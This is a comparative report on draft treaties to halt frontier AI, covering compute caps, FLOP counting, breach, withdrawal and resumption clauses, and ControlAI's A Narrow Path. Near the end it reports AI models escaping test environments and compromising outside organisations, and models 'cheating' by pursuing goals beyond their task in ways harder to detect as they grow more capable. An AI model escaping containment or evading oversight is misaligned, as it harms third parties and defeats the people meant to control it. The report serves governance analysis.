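# How Draft Treaties to Halt Frontier AI Define Breach and Resumption

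## What an agreement to halt frontier AI has to define

Draft treaties to halt frontier AI are proposed international agreements under which states would stop developing the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Advocacy and policy groups have published them since 2023. Their main aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, at least until someone can show that it is safe to build. States that join would give up something valuable and trust rivals to do the same, so the treaty has to define clearly which work they must stop and when they may resume it.

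This report compares five texts, two of them written as treaty articles. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI helped to write the first, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (2023). The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and contains fifteen articles with commentary. The other three are policy proposals, which describe an agreement without drafting its clauses: ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024 to 2025) by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the last of these, calls its work the "contours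 of a possible treaty".

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted any of the five drafts or put one forward for negotiation. Two of the drafters were still campaigning that September. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged states not to wait for another warning shot. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Legislators have so far focused on domestic law, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in the United States and Britain. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations until a federal review process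 exists. The bill was still in committee in November.

### Training, post-training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on data, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. The first stage, pre-training, usually has a language model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then changes the model further, for instance with examples of good answers, or with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, which leaves its parameters unchanged.

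Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting, which means giving a finished model better instructions. They also count any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training, so a company that resumed pre-training an old model would face the draft's tighter limit for post-training.

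### Counting the computation

The usual measure of a training run is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the number of arithmetic steps the whole run takes. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of steps a chip can perform each second. The total follows from four quantities:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which one NVIDIA A100 chip runs at full utilisation, or 312 trillion operations per second, and performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week.

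Scher and colleagues work through a more realistic one. They take sixteen H100s, a later NVIDIA chip, running in an 8-bit number format called FP8 at 50 percent utilisation. In that format an H100 performs about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. After 7.3 days, or roughly 631,000 seconds, the total is

$$16 \times (1.98 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5 \times 631{,}000 \approx 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

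A run a hundred times larger on the same sixteen chips would take two years. The reason to limit the size of unmonitored clusters as well as the size of runs is that a prohibited run would be impractically slow on a small enough cluster.

The same chips run half as fast in the 16-bit number format FP16 as in 8-bit formats, so a developer might argue that each 8-bit operation should count as half an operation. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the FP16 equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. Anyone without access to chip records can estimate the total from the model's size and training data, at about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

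Deciding which operations to count toward the total is harder. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed, and they advised counting pre-training alone. They wrote that fine-tuning typically added about 1 percent and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. A recital of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The 2024 advice now looks outdated. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemical paper but specific on this point, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5 and got the better model through post-training. A treaty that counted only pre-training would rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

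### Why the drafts cap computation

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. If a government waits to test the trained model, the dangerous system will already exist. Containing it would then mean controlling who runs it as well as who trains it, which they expect to need more invasive measures. They call computation "an available proxy" for capability. A developer can estimate it before the run begins, and frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can look for.

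The best recent evidence that pre-training computation is a good proxy for capability comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which compares models by the computation spent on pre-training them. Across model families, the raw scores of pre-trained models often fail to rise with computation, but the upper edge of scores after post-training rises much more consistently. The second result is more useful for setting a cap, which has to account for the best model someone could build below the limit much more than the typical one. But the same analysis finds that only one underlying dimension of performance rises clearly with pre-training computation, so a specific dangerous skill may not follow that trend.

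### The case against the proxy

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher. Hooker called the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also argued that nobody had justified the thresholds then in law, $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU and $10^{26}$ in a since-revoked American executive order, over any other number, and that the rules specified FLOP so loosely that developers could game the count.

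Some of her examples are weaker than they look. She points out that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters, but parameter count does not determine FLOP, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a large one trained on little. She is still right that better data and methods keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. But her remedy, a threshold that adjusts itself to a percentile of each year's models, is poorly suited to a halt because it would move with the frontier that a halt is meant to keep still.

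Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker's paper lacked nuance, but they defended thresholds only as an initial filter. In their scheme, thresholds pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and evaluations then help decide what should happen to them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concludes that they may work best as a simple first screen, if regulators use them at all. A treaty cap does what these works advise against, because it prohibits any planned run that exceeds the number.

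Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on a threshold, provided that regulators can later remove the ones that prove unnecessary. A halt could qualify, but only if the agreement includes a working procedure for lifting it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) goes further and suggests that thresholds may be the only tenable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. But its easy case is registration, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a developer. For rules that keep a model off the market, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt.

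The most damaging objection for a treaty is that developers can improve a model's results by using more computation at inference, without more training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from estimates that ten times more inference computation often improves results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. His rule of thumb adds 0.7 of an order of magnitude of effective training for every order of magnitude of inference. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for new training, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about $10^{26.8}$ FLOP, since $24 + 0.7 \times 4 = 26.8$. Ord adds that with many techniques, more inference stops helping beyond some point, although developers were quickly raising that point. The MIRI draft's cap on training would not forbid inference on this scale,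 though it would probably run in monitored facilities, where inspectors could see it, because it needs many chips.

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), written with treaty verification in mind, lists two more ways to stay under a threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one. The other is fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training.

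A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator would have a growing number of models to review. Under a ban, the projection roughly indicates how many training runs developers would otherwise want to carry out, and so how much pressure enforcement would face.

The drafters concede much of this. Scher and colleagues cite Hooker as well as Heim and Koessler, but leave the full debate aside. They respond by setting the cap low, letting a technical body revise it, and restricting research so that better methods do not erode it. They also admit that an innovation making much better use of inference would pose a major risk to the agreement, and that their design could fail if governments wait too long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a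 white paper in favour of a "pause button", defends computation as an objective if indirect measure that permits early intervention, and wants regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly. Allowing revision is sensible, but it shifts the difficulty from setting the threshold to deciding who may change it.

### Four kinds of clause

If a company in a member state trains a model with twice the permitted FLOP, at least four parts of an agreement affect what happens next.

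The prohibition makes the company's run unlawful, but whether the state has broken the agreement depends on the definition of breach, because only states are parties. Under the MIRI draft, a party must not permit such runs, and if it discovers one it must halt and report it. A government that did both immediately could plausibly claim to have complied, but one that knowingly ignored the run could not. Omissions also count as breach, so a state that fails to update its declared inventory of AI chips is in breach even if nobody has trained anything dangerous.

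The agreement must also define what other parties may do about a breach. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft lists measures from trade restrictions up to targeted military action in extreme cases. Finally, the agreement must set the conditions for ending the halt. A state can fully cure its breach without bringing these conditions any closer to being met. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also needs a trigger, because its pause is not in force from the start. In the Existential Risk Observatory's outline, a network of national AI safety institutes oversees audits of models above a compute threshold and may pause development if it finds the risks unacceptable.

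A draft agreement can be exact about what it prohibits and vague about when the prohibition should end. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their prohibition at a specific power of ten. In the accompanying report, they write that the conditions for lifting it "may include" a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods work.

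Resumption ends the halt for every party, and somebody has to declare that its conditions have been met. It is easy to confuse with permission to restart a single run or with one state's withdrawal. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause a worrying run and later let it proceed while the general limits stay in place. If a state withdraws, the agreement continues for the rest. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and during that time the coalition may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to pursue ASI.

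### Four questions for every text

The same four questions apply to each draft, both to its account of breach and to its account of resumption.

1. What is the measure? It might be FLOP, a count of chips, a test of capabilities or the judgement of experts.
2. Who takes the measurement? A developer reporting on itself, a national agency and a foreign inspector have different access and different reasons to shade the result.
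3. Who decides what the measurement means? An inspector may establish that a run used a certain number of operations without having any authority to call it a breach.
4. What holds if the parties disagree?

The fourth matters most between rivals, and the same answer can have opposite effects within one agreement. If nothing changes without consensus, the halt stays in force when the parties disagree about whether AI has become safe enough to resume development. But when they disagree about whether one of them has cheated, the same rule prevents a finding, and the accused state can carry on.

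## The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (2023)

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published the earliest of the five texts in November 2023, when both worked at ControlAI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits the treaty to them, and Wasil posted it online as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They hoped that governments would use it as a template. It has fourteen short articles, several of them adapted from nuclear treaties. The main prohibition is expressed as a single number, and most of the provisions for implementing it are left for later negotiation.

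### The blueprint behind it

The drafters cite an earlier proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC, 2023), by the policy researcher Tolga Bilge. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Bilge's public profile links to both TAISC and the site of an open letter, *Urging an international AI treaty*, which has similar components, including a shared laboratory, a compliance commission and a procedure for lowering the thresholds as algorithms improve.

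| | TAISC blueprint | Miotti and Wasil's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | $10^{23}$ FLOP: only the joint laboratory may develop models above it | $10^{21}$ FLOP: developers and users must follow national safety rules |
| Upper threshold | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP: nobody may develop models above it | $10^{24}$ FLOP: nobody may develop, hold or use models above it |
| International body | A commission and a laboratory | An agency that the parties promise to negotiate |

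Like the blueprint, the treaty has two compute thresholds and a complete ban above the higher one. However, its ban starts at a threshold 25 times lower, and it leaves out Bilge's laboratory. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took an estimated $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, which is ten times the treaty's limit. Under the blueprint, the laboratory could have built it.

A month earlier, in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had themselves called for a shared institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). The treaty equates AGI, or artificial general intelligence, with human-level AI. According to Scholefield and colleagues, MAGIC would develop models above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The treaty uses the same threshold but makes no exception for MAGIC, which creates a problem for its procedure for ending the ban.

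### The two thresholds in Article II

Article II sets a Danger Threshold at $10^{21}$ FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold at $10^{24}$. One H100 chip, running in an 8-bit format at half its top speed, performs $10^{21}$ operations in about 12 days. A thousand H100s would perform $10^{24}$ in the same time.

Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The article gives examples, such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities, but it sets no minimum, so each government decides what is appropriate. The duty also covers users, so a law firm that drafts letters with a mid-sized model would have to show compliance. In other proposals surveyed by Scholefield and colleagues, regulation starts at thresholds between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. A ministry that enforced the $10^{21}$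 FLOP threshold literally would probably spend much of its time on students and small firms.

Each state "undertakes to prohibit" both civilian and military systems above the Moratorium Threshold. If a company secretly exceeds the threshold, its government breaks the treaty only if it never banned such runs or failed to take the "appropriate measures" that Article V requires to enforce the ban. Article IV also requires governments to develop and test emergency plans for stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. The treaty evidently anticipates that some runs will cross it, and a government that stopped one promptly would have a good defence.

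### Models that already existed

The treaty's abstract describes the cap as a ban on developing large systems, but Article II.1 covers their "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use". It contains no exemption for existing models and no transition period.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months before the draft appeared. If the United States had joined, it would have had to make OpenAI switch the model off and delete its parameters, and make every customer stop using it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, would be harder to remove. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about $5 \times 10^{24}$, both exceed the threshold. A government would have to outlaw files already on private computers, and it would have no reliable way to find them all.

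The abstract mentions only development, so Miotti and Wasil may not have intended all of this. But a government that left existing models running would be relying on the abstract against the plain wording of a treaty article. The MIRI draft, by contrast, aims to preserve access to current AI applications that Scher and colleagues consider safe.

The ban on possession also makes the threshold harder to lower later. Suppose the parties cut it to $10^{23}$ FLOP because better algorithms had made smaller runs dangerous. Every model between the old limit and the new one would become unlawful to own, including models whose developers had followed the rules. Companies that had built products on them would lobby against the change, and governments would have a reason to delay it.

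Article II is also ambiguous because the compute "required to develop" a system could mean the amount its developer used or the least that anyone would now need. If better methods made it possible to build a system equal to GPT-4 with $10^{23}$ FLOP, OpenAI could argue that the original no longer exceeds the cap. The treaty also has no rule for adding the compute used in fine-tuning or distillation to that of the original model.

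### Counting only 32-bit operations

Article I defines FLOP as single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers, but developers do much of their training in the faster 16-bit or 8-bit formats. If a developer carried out a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, in an 8-bit format, the definition would allow at least three different counts of its FLOP.

| How a government reads the definition | Total | Result |
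|---|---|---|
| Only 32-bit operations count | A fraction of the run, possibly a very small one | Probably permitted |
| An 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 32-bit one | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Exactly at the cap, so not above it |
| Every operation counts as one | $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

The most literal count would leave the treaty without effect, and international law requires parties to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its purpose. The literal count is also disputable, because many AI chips multiply numbers in a low-precision format and then add up the results in 32 bits. A government would find it easier to defend converting operations by bit width, since a 32-bit operation involves more work than an 8-bit one and a definition that names a format seems to imply that other formats should be converted into it.

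Miotti and Wasil probably meant to count every operation once, since people usually estimate the size of training runs that way. They could have fixed the problem with one sentence, as Scher and colleagues later did by specifying how to count lower-precision formats. Without that sentence, each government would choose a method when writing its national law, and two governments could enforce limits that differ by a factor of four while both claimed to comply.

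### What counts as human-level AI

Article II.4 requires states to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI, ASI and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, whatever their size. This is meant to cover very capable models that a better method could produce with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP, which a compute cap would miss. The treaty does not restrict research into such methods. Article I defines "algorithmic improvement", but no later article uses the term.

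The treaty defines human-level AI as AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", not confined to a narrow field. It does not specify whether the human standard is an average adult or an expert, how many tasks count as a wide variety, or who chooses the tests.

A hypothetical case shows how governments might fight over these words. Suppose an American company releases a new model and an independent group tests it on puzzles that most people can solve. The model solves about two thirds of them with the group's standard software for connecting a model to the test, and nearly all of them with software the company designed for its own model. The testers publish both scores and decline to call the model human-level.

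A government accusing the United States of hosting human-level AI would cite the higher score, and the United States would respond with the lower score and the testers' caution. Both would have real evidence, but the treaty does not assign anyone to decide between them.

The accuser would have the better case on the wording, because Article I requires only the ability to do a wide variety of tasks, while many people reserve the term AGI for a system that can do nearly everything a person can. A model can meet the Article I standard and still fail at many tasks. On a generous reading, chatbots that people have used for years could also meet it, and few governments would agree to a ban that covered them.

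If the model had taken more than $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, as GPT-4 did, Article II.1 would prohibit it whether or not it counted as AGI. The definition of AGI would matter only for a smaller model with similar abilities. If that model met the definition, II.4 would prohibit developing or using it, but not possessing or transferring it. A government that found a human-level model trained with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have to stop people from using it, but could lawfully keep the file or give it to another state.

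### Reporting hardware and accusing another party

Article V relies on self-reporting. Each state must declare the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". A reader who commented on the posted draft pointed out that the treaty does not define a large concentration. It does define advanced hardware, as chips that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold, but a single H100 meets that description. A government that spread fifty thousand chips over fifty buildings could therefore claim that it had no large concentration to report. The treaty also does not name the authorities that would receive the declarations.

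The parties "recognize" that the reporting system must allow others to verify declared sites and detect secret ones, and that a protocol is needed under which independent evaluators could investigate inside their borders. However, their only firm duty on inspections is to negotiate that protocol in good faith, so foreign inspectors have no right to enter a data centre when the treaty takes effect.

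The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also left the details of inspection to later agreements, but its parties could assign the work to an existing body, the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Article III*, a commentary on a treaty draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that the agency dates from 1957 and that AI has no equivalent. The NPT also required talks on inspections to begin within 180 days and agreements to take effect within eighteen months after that, whereas Miotti and Wasil set no deadline. Arms control talks can take years. The START treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same book's website.

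The treaty does not make clear whom a party must tell if it suspects another party's army of training a model above the cap. Article II.5 requires governments to tell the UN Security Council when they suspect an "individual or group" of developing highly dangerous AI, but a foreign army may or may not count as a group. Article VIII requires governments to report suspected noncompliance but names no recipient, though it provides for a hotline between leaders. The treaty also does not specify what the Security Council should do if the case reaches it. The Council could still act under its own powers, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, can each veto a resolution.

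An insider might supply the missing proof, and Article VIII directs governments to protect whistleblowers. But Article I's definition covers only people who report to the state where the work takes place or to a "trusted international agency". Until such an agency exists, a military researcher would have to report the government's violation to that same government to qualify for protection.

Article XII then requires the two parties to consult and try to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. They could choose arbitration only if the accused agreed. The article repeats a paragraph from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) almost word for word. The nuclear treaty adds that the meeting of its parties may help, for instance by offering its good offices or recommending a time limit. Miotti and Wasil left this out, so nobody has the authority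 to find a breach, and an accused government can deny the charge indefinitely.

The accuser can still lawfully withdraw, or it can argue that general treaty law lets it suspend its own obligations after a serious violation by another party. Either option would free it to train large models too. It would then be responding to a suspected breach, on its own judgement of the evidence, by joining the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

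### Evidence for lifting the ban

Under Article VI.3, the Moratorium Threshold "may be lifted" if an international agency acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and ASI. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency. If they never agree on one, nobody can make the finding, and the ban continues indefinitely.

The treaty does not explain what would make evidence compelling. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil offer a partial answer. They want developers to prove safety instead of leaving regulators to prove danger. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the paper, a developer would ideally show an understanding of how its system reaches conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet and suggest that broader risk assessments may have to be used instead. Their treaty adopts neither standard,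 so an agency whose members disagreed about safety would also disagree about how much proof to demand.

The agency would also have trouble gathering the evidence. Article VI.2 makes it responsible for researching "highly powerful" systems, but Article II obliges every party to prohibit anyone from developing or possessing a system above the cap. If Switzerland had joined, a laboratory in Geneva would be subject to Swiss law. Read strictly, the treaty requires the agency to show that it can safely build something its host must forbid. MAGIC would have solved this problem, since *Taking control* describes it as a secure institution that would do research on advanced AI under international governance.

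Another comment on the draft praised the absence of any such exception. The commenter argued that AGI is dangerous because nobody knows how to build it safely, so it doesn't matter who builds it. If the cap is low enough to be clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if it is not, MAGIC cannot safely exceed it either. The commenter added that people can accept a rule with no exceptions more easily than one that exempts a privileged group.

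The argument is persuasive for the early years of a halt, when nobody could justify letting the agency proceed, but it is weaker as a permanent rule. Without any exception, all the evidence would have to come from theory and models below the cap, and a sceptical government could always reply that larger systems might behave differently. A supervised exception, granted in small steps after the agency had met a written standard, would let the parties test their safety methods, but it would also create the kind of project the commenter feared.

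Even a successful finding would not clearly end the halt. Article VI.3 lifts only the compute threshold, so Article II.4 would still ban human-level AI and ASI. Companies could train very large models only if their capabilities stayed below human level. To lift that ban, the parties would have to amend Article II.4, but the treaty has no amendment procedure.

The condition also concerns the agency's own ability to build safely. If the agency met it and the threshold were lifted for everyone, less careful developers would benefit from a standard they had not met. The preamble suggests a stricter test, under which the international community is confident that humans can control the technology and the necessary governance measures exist. Governments opposed to lifting the ban would quote it, although a preamble only guides the interpretation of the articles.

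### Revising the thresholds and withdrawing

The parties must hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Article III acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, so the threshold was clearly expected to fall. But the treaty contains no voting rule, and the conference can only "review" the threshold and "discuss possible changes". Article VI gives the agency the job of adjusting it.

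Until the agency exists, the conference could try to amend the treaty formally. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that wanted to keep the cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP could therefore refuse a lower one and remain a member, and different countries might end up with different caps. Meanwhile, as algorithms improved, developers could train increasingly capable models under the existing cap.

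The treaty enters into force sixty days after any two states have ratified it. The United States and China could therefore begin without waiting for the rest of the world, but two countries with no frontier AI companies could also bring the treaty into force without halting any frontier AI development.

Withdrawing from the treaty is much easier than lifting the ban. A state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from the NPT. A rival's progress in AI would be an obvious event to cite. The state must explain its reasons, but nobody can reject them.

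Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, twice the period in the NPT. The NPT requires notice to every other party and the Security Council, but this treaty requires notice only to the UN Secretary-General. During the six months, the departing state must still obey the cap, but it may buy chips, build data centres and prepare its training data. The treaty does not require it to give any of these up when it leaves. A government that wanted to resume training would therefore find it quicker to withdraw than to persuade an agency, which might not exist, to allow it.

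### Comments on the draft

The first commenter had two further doubts. One was that Article VII might put some countries off, because it commits the parties to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world. The risk seems small, since the article sets no amount and requires only good-faith collaboration. Scholefield and colleagues even consider benefit-sharing one of the two most promising incentives for joining, along with trade.

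The commenter also asked what Article IX would involve in practice. It obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race and preventing future ones, which by itself would require governments to do little more than hold talks. The NPT contains a nearly identical promise about nuclear arms, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years later.

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a forum post about AI treaties in general, argues that the important questions are whether a shared danger exists and whether governments can verify and enforce an agreement, not what the exact rules are. It says governments should start negotiating before they have settled the details. This reasonably answers complaints about the draft's 32-bit definition, which a competent negotiator could fix quickly. It is a weaker answer to the lack of inspectors and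 of anyone to judge a breach, because verification and enforcement depend on them.

Wasil invited others to strengthen the treaty and describe its limits on computation in more detail. Neither drafter is known to have replied publicly to the comments, and the September 2025 revision appears to have left the articles unchanged. By then Miotti had turned to a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, which he wrote with Bilge and two others.

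## ControlAI's A Narrow Path (2024)

In October 2024, a year after the treaty with the single compute cap, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan that also bans some kinds of AI based on their capabilities. ControlAI argues that nobody knows how to control AI far more powerful than humans, so any attempt to build it risks extinction. It wanted a response that would solve the problem for at least twenty years. It also wanted countries to coordinate that response, because one imposed by a single country would create new dangers.

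Readers of the forum where ControlAI posted the plan questioned some of its evidence for urgency. ControlAI claimed that the people building AI publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of when, not if. One reader checked the two cited sources and found that their authors said only what they expect or think possible. The correction matters less to the case for the ban, which requires only a serious chance that somebody will build superintelligence.

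### Three phases

Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should establish immediately. If governments implement them correctly, ControlAI expects them to stop anyone from developing ASI for the next twenty years. In Phase 1, Stability, governments build international institutions so that the controls survive secret projects and rivalry between states. Phase 2, Flourishing, begins once that system is stable. Researchers then work on the scientific foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

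Because the national laws come first, a country that moved early would restrain its own companies before any treaty restrained foreign ones. ControlAI's Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence built anywhere threatens every nation, so a government that stops its own companies removes one source of danger to itself. This is a good reason to adopt a domestic ban early, but a government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might still prefer to build it first.

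The Phase 0 policies aim at four safety conditions:

- AIs do not improve other AIs.
- AIs are not capable of breaking out of their environment.
- AIs are not "unbounded", which roughly means that developers can predict and limit what they will do.
- AIs do not reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

The plan also requires developers to make a valid safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe to use, before they deploy it. It relies on licences and computation mainly for the fourth condition. The first two depend on how people use a system and what it can do, so a breach of either is quite different from an oversized training run.

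### AI systems that improve other AI systems

The plan bars AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". ControlAI wants to keep any feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research slow enough for humans to supervise. It also worries that a determined group could use AI to break through limits that governments set. This second concern applies to compute caps, because AIs doing research might be much faster than people at finding methods that make a fixed cap less effective.

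Under the plan, a developer may let an AI assistant correct typos or write trivial functions, but may not let a language model train itself by optimising its own parameters. Much of modern AI development falls between these two extreme examples. During post-training, for instance, developers often use one model to grade another's answers. The grades directly influence how the graded model's parameters change, so a regulator could reasonably call this a major role. The developer could reply that its staff chose the grader, wrote the marking criteria and checked a sample of the results.

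When a reader objected that the rule would be too unpopular to enact, ControlAI answered that it covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code themselves. A program that a person wrote to try out hundreds of training settings would therefore remain lawful, even though it improves AI. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system are found systems. So the definition spares ordinary software but still covers the coding assistants that AI companies would most like to use.

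The exemption also doesn't settle who wrote the search program if a chatbot drafts it and an engineer edits it. An inspector would have to decide whether the chatbot's contribution was major, and could check the company's code history and its employees' conversations with the chatbot. Counting lines would be misleading, because ten lines containing a new training method may matter more than ten thousand lines of routine code. A company could also have staff retype the chatbot's suggestions so that the records show only human work.

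A workable rule would probably list prohibited practices, such as letting a model choose and run training experiments without a person approving each one. The list would miss some dangerous uses, but companies would know in advance what they had to stop doing. The current wording gives them a strong incentive to argue that every contribution was minor.

### Systems able to escape

The second condition prohibits AIs "capable of breaking out of their environment". An environment is the set of computers and permissions that the developer has given a system. In a test of hacking skills, it might be a closed network with no internet access. Because the condition covers capability, a developer can violate it even if the system has never escaped.

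An actual escape is the clearest evidence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations.

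The OpenAI incident would be fairly easy to judge under the plan. The models got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, which shows that they were capable of escape. If OpenAI argued that the environment was badly built and that a better one would have held the same models, a regulator should reject that defence unless the fault was so basic that exploiting it took no skill. The condition would mean very little if developers could blame every escape on the environment.

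The Anthropic incident is harder to judge. According to Mondaq, the models had internet access because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, and the models had not deliberately tried to get out. Anthropic could argue that they didn't break out, since they already had access. An accuser would answer that models able to break into three outside organisations could probably break out of a test network too. The accuser's argument seems stronger about capability, although it infers the ability to do one kind of hacking from another.

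If no escape has happened, the evidence has to come from tests. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the testers may have missed a method of escape or the system may behave differently when it has more time. Britain's AI Security Institute has studied what it calls cheating, in which a model pursues goals outside its assigned task or breaks rules it was given. According to Mondaq, the institute found that cheating could become harder to detect as models grow more capable. Tests would then become less reliable for more capable systems, which are the most important ones for the ban to catch.

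### Superintelligence in the British bill

ControlAI has since written the ban on superintelligence into a draft law, Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating ASI in Britain and, according to Miotti, require the country to champion an international agreement against it.

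The bill defines ASI as a system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Many other definitions compare a system with human intelligence. Under the bill, a court would have to decide what the system could do to the authorities, not whether it was cleverer than a person at nearly every task.

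This definition is closer to the danger that ControlAI describes, but it may also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. A specialised hacking system that could disable police communications across the country might meet the definition even if it were useless at everything else. The words "because of its capability" help a little, since the damage must come from what the system can do and not, say, from a false rumour about it. A prosecutor would still have to prove an ability that nobody could safely demonstrate on the real authorities. The best available evidence would be an exercise on a copy of a government network, and the developer would dispute how realistic it was.

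The Hugging Face attack would not meet the definition on its own. It showed that AI models could defeat one company's security, whereas the definition concerns public authorities and serious damage to national security. The attack would still give a regulator good reason to test the models further.

The definition would also be hard to use in an international agreement. If every country copied the bill and substituted its own name, each would ban only systems that threatened its own security. An American military system that could paralyse the British state but was designed to obey the American one would count as ASI under British law but possibly not under American law. A treaty would need a common definition that covered harm to any party, and governments with powerful cyber forces would probably resist it.

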